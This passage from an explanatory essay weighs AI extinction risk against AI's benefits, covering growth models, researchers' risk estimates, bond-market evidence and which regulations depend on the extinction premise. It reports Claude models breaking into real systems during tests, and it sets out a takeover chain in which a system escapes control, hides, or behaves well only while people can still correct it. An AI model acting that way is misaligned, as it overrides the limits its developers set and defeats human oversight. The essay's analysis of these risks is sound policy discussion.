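If γ is 2, even infinite wealth doesn't justify a risk above about 7%, but doubled lifespans combined with fast growth justify a risk of 29%. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units", so the limit on how much consumption can benefit people doesn't matter. This is the strongest reply to anyone who would stop AI whatever the consequences, because people also die while they wait for cures. Amodei accepts the point even as he asks for a slower pace, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

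The high cutoffs assume that society must adopt AI now or never. Jones notes that waiting may be best for as long as it makes AI safer. On his figures, AI would save 0.5% of the population from dying each year. Counting lives alone, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about half a percentage point. ‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’, an extension of the model for effective altruists, adds the option of a pause. Its author later found an error in the code, and in the corrected version pausing is the best choice under some assumptions.

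Jones also asks when a planner who cares about everyone should stop, but nothing in his model would make a company stop at the same point. Even the planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certainty that 10% of people die. Anyone who agrees with Parfit would accept less risk than the tables suggest.

### The numbers researchers give

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is over, Ingham reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed with him. According to Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* instead refers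 to the chance that AI *could* kill everyone, which might mean only that it would be able to.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings, sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", though he gave no figure (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). Such worries extend well beyond Anthropic, and more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, 2026).

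The most widely quoted figure comes from a 2022 survey of 738 machine-learning researchers. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, cite its median estimate of a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. That question was about people losing control of AI. Another random group, asked about the same outcome from AI advances of any kind, gave a median of 5%. The broader event can't be less likely than the narrower one, so the wording of the question or chance differences between the groups must have affected the answers.

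Other forecasters give much lower figures. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI specialist put it at 3%. Neither group has a track record on this question, because nobody can check a forecast of extinction and then improve. Superforecasters are good at predicting world events, but they underestimated recent AI progress more than the experts did. Safety researchers know the systems better, but many chose their jobs because they were already worried.

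These estimates are therefore too rough for an exact calculation, but they are good evidence that many well-informed people don't consider the risk negligible. Using the range still makes more sense than treating the risk as zero, which is also an estimate. Whether the range matters depends on how much the rule costs. A rule that removed a hundredth of the risk would cut the chance of extinction by 1 in 1,000 on Hubinger's figure and by about 1 in 26,000 on the superforecasters'. At $340 billion for each 1 in 10,000, those reductions are worth about $3.4 trillion and $130 billion to Americans. A rule that cost $1 billion would be worth it on either figure, while a slowdown that cost $1 trillion would be worth it only on Hubinger's.

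### Science fiction and warning shots

Huang rejects the premise. In a July 2026 interview for Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington*, he called the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense" and "science fiction", and told policymakers not to restrict AI over scenarios that have not materialised. That advice is reasonable for most products, but once extinction has materialised it is too late to restrict anything, so policymakers following it would never act on the risk, however likely it was. H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in 1914, decades before they existed, and also about a man who could make himself invisible, so a scenario's appearance in fiction isn't much evidence either way.

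A more serious objection is that extinction requires a long chain of events. Somebody would have to build a system able to overpower humanity, its aims would have to conflict with ours, its makers would have to miss the problem, the system would have to escape their control, and everyone else would have to fail to stop it. If each of these five steps has a 50% chance, given the earlier ones, the chance of extinction is about 3%. At 20% per step it is 0.03%, and at 80% it is 33%. A long chain is a reason to examine each step, but it doesn't show that the total is tiny. The steps also tend to occur together, because a system that can overpower humanity is probably good at hiding and escaping too.

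Killing everyone would also be very hard. A disease would have to reach remote islands and submarine crews. In 2025 Michael Vermeer and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, studied nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate overheating of the climate. They thought nuclear weapons probably couldn't cause extinction. They couldn't rule out the other two methods, but thought it would be extremely difficult to cause extinction with either. This is a good reason to think extinction is much less likely than an ordinary catastrophe.

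Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, collect these and many other objections and sort them by the mistake they think each one makes, so their survey is more useful as a checklist than as a neutral assessment. It includes the claims that advanced AI is too far off to worry about, that it is impossible, and that nobody can work on its safety before it exists. Recent progress has weakened all three. They also reply to the argument about long chains by pointing out that AI is already harmful and grows more dangerous as it improves. A sceptic could accept this and still doubt that AI will kill everyone.

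The objection in their survey that best supports the market argument comes from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. He expected AI systems to fail in smaller ways before failing in ways that could cause extinction, and he expected people to learn from the smaller failures. If he is right, markets and courts can correct the problem before it threatens human survival.

The record since July partly supports him. OpenAI slowed down because of the attack on Hugging Face, which also helped change Amodei's mind. Hall reports that Anthropic disclosed three incidents that month in which its Claude models broke into real systems because tests had been connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic first blamed its operations more than the models. In September, after finding a fourth incident, it emphasised the models' biased reasoning and recklessness.

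Anthropic did learn something, but the change of diagnosis matters because a company that blames a badly connected test will fix the connection rather than change how it trains models, as it would have to if it blamed a reckless model. Small failures also give no warning of a system that behaves well only while people can still correct it, though researchers disagree about how likely such a system is. Even if every danger first appears as a small failure, people outside the lab can learn from that failure only if they hear about it.

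### When tiny chances justify anything

Some people worry that the expected-value argument justifies too much. Suppose 10 million billion people could live in the future if humanity survives. A rule that cut the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would then save 10,000 lives on average, so the argument would favor it over a vaccine certain to save 5,000. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, because anyone who invents a large enough disaster can demand almost anything to prevent it.

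In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. If AI doesn't lengthen lives and people stop discounting the future, the acceptable risk falls to zero, even when AI brings infinite consumption. But if AI halves the death rate and γ is 2, moving to a very low discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because so many future people would enjoy the longer lives.

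The case for acting doesn't depend on any of this. The $340 billion figure counts only Americans alive today, and even the superforecasters' estimate is about 1 in 260, far higher than one in a trillion. Aircraft designers already have to keep the chance of a catastrophic system failure below about one in a billion per flight hour.

A tiny chance of catastrophe can also count against a rule. The rule might move development to a more careless country, or create a world authority that nobody could remove, and a permanent dictatorship would itself be an existential catastrophe. Supporters of a rule should therefore show how it would reduce the risk, especially if they are labs that would gain from regulatory capture.

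### Does fear of extinction crowd out present harms?

Huang thinks talk of extinction scares people away from useful AI. Many critics of AI companies complain instead that it distracts lawmakers from present harms, such as biased software that turns down job applicants. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of this complaint in 2025, in three experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. People who read headlines about existential risk became more worried about it but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern.

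Legislators' time is more limited than readers' capacity to worry, so a bill on superintelligence could still displace one on hiring software. But the same measures often address both concerns. The case for better security, for example, doesn't require a view on extinction. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall that the recent incidents have mostly been security incidents, and that improving security may be a more attainable first step. Nidhi Aggarwal of the security company HackerOne said that 10,000 agents working together will eventually find a way in.

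### Would financial markets show the danger?

If AI really might end the world, investors with trillions of dollars at stake should have noticed. Chow and colleagues argue that the evidence would appear in real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates. In a simple version of the theory,

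r = ρ + x + γg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, x is the yearly chance of extinction and g is the growth of consumption. With γ at 1, impatience of 1% and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If investors expected growth of 30%, it would be 31%.

Rates have never been close to that. In the online essay that became their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong. When Halperin updated the argument in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the normal range. This is evidence against Silicon Valley's hopes as much as its fears, so Huang can't easily cite it against extinction while promising an enormous boom.

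The argument is much weaker against the risks that researchers describe. A 10% chance of extinction over ten years is about 1% a year, so in the formula it raises the rate by only about one percentage point. If the danger then passed, the effect on a 30-year rate would be about 0.35 points. Halperin says it would be hard to tell from interest rates that investors expected growth to rise to 5%, even though that would move rates by two or three points. So normal rates are good evidence that investors don't think extinction is nearly certain, but they can't rule out Hubinger's estimate.

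Investors also can't collect on a bet that everyone will die, and people who fear extinction may not save much less. Someone who sees a 10% chance of dying by 2036 still needs a pension in the other 90% of cases. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Growth can bring better products as well as more of them, and people might save more if they expected to be able to buy a cure for cancer later.

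Real yields, the inflation-adjusted returns on bonds, have since risen further, and in August 2026 they reached levels that major economies had not seen for over ten years. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, linked the rise to heavy borrowing by governments and AI companies. But expectations about AI don't seem to explain it. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, found that estimates of the long-run real rate in the United States had risen by about one point since 2020, but fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points around major AI releases. Long-term yields also hardly moved when AI shares fell sharply in November. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, takes this as a sign that government deficits are responsible for the rise in yields.

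*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines 30 AI model releases from November 2022 to December 2025. US bond yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner. In the paper's simplest model, the average release lowered either expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points.

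An extreme outcome could be good or bad, and in an earlier version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi show that "doom" and "bliss" affect prices the same way, because money is useless to the dead and to people who already have everything. The simple model also gives odd results if the effects are permanent and add up. Thirty releases would have cut investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about three percentage points, so their initial estimate would have had to be at least that high.

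Yields may have fallen for less dramatic reasons. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that yields can fall without hopes for growth falling, since good news about AI could make government debt safer by improving public finances. AI might also enrich wealthy households that save much of their income, and their extra saving could push yields down. The type of model seems to matter too, since *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones. Andrews and Farboodi say their data can't settle which explanation is right.

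Even if bond investors forecast the risk of extinction perfectly, their forecast would not make AI safer. If they added a percentage point to interest rates for that risk, every borrower would pay it, including hospitals and house buyers, so a careless AI lab would pay no more for the risk than a careful one.

### Which rules need the extinction premise?

The size of the possible harm matters most when a rule is expensive. Suppose an industry-wide slowdown would cost Americans $300 billion a year in delayed benefits. If the worst likely outcome were a $550 billion disaster, the slowdown would have to cut the yearly chance of it by about 55 percentage points to justify that cost, which is hardly credible. If the worst likely outcome were human extinction, cutting the yearly chance by about 1 in 11,000 would be enough.

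| Rule | Case without extinction | What extinction adds |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents and near misses | Strong: possible victims can protect themselves | Near misses may be the only warning |
| Contain and monitor agents during tests | Strong after the attack on Hugging Face | A reason to spend more on it |
| Test models for hacking and weapons abilities before release | Strong if the tests are reliable and fairly cheap | A reason to test for loss of control too |
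| Let officials block training or use inside a lab | Arguable, because the cost and the room for abuse are greater | A much stronger case, since the harm could start before release |
| Limit the speed of progress across the industry | Weak unless very large disasters are likely | Most of the case |
| Ban superintelligent AI worldwide | Very weak | Nearly all of the case |

Someone who agrees with Huang about extinction could therefore still support the first three rules. Huang already backs outside auditors and thinks a lab that can't contain its experiments should shut down, so he disagrees with the rules' supporters mainly about whether the law should require these things.

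A limit on AI improving itself is harder to classify because the reason for it changes with its length. A two-week wait before a new model helps to build its successor is a small burden and gives testers time to find ordinary faults, so it makes sense even without a risk of extinction, but the case for a two-year wait would depend on that risk.

Supporters of a worldwide ban have to believe not just that extinction is possible, but that the risk is high enough to outweigh the cures and wealth people would give up, and that governments could catch a country that cheated. Amodei wants democracies to seek agreements with authoritarian governments, but warns that verifying compliance would be difficult. If only the countries with the most careful labs obeyed a ban, it might increase the risk.
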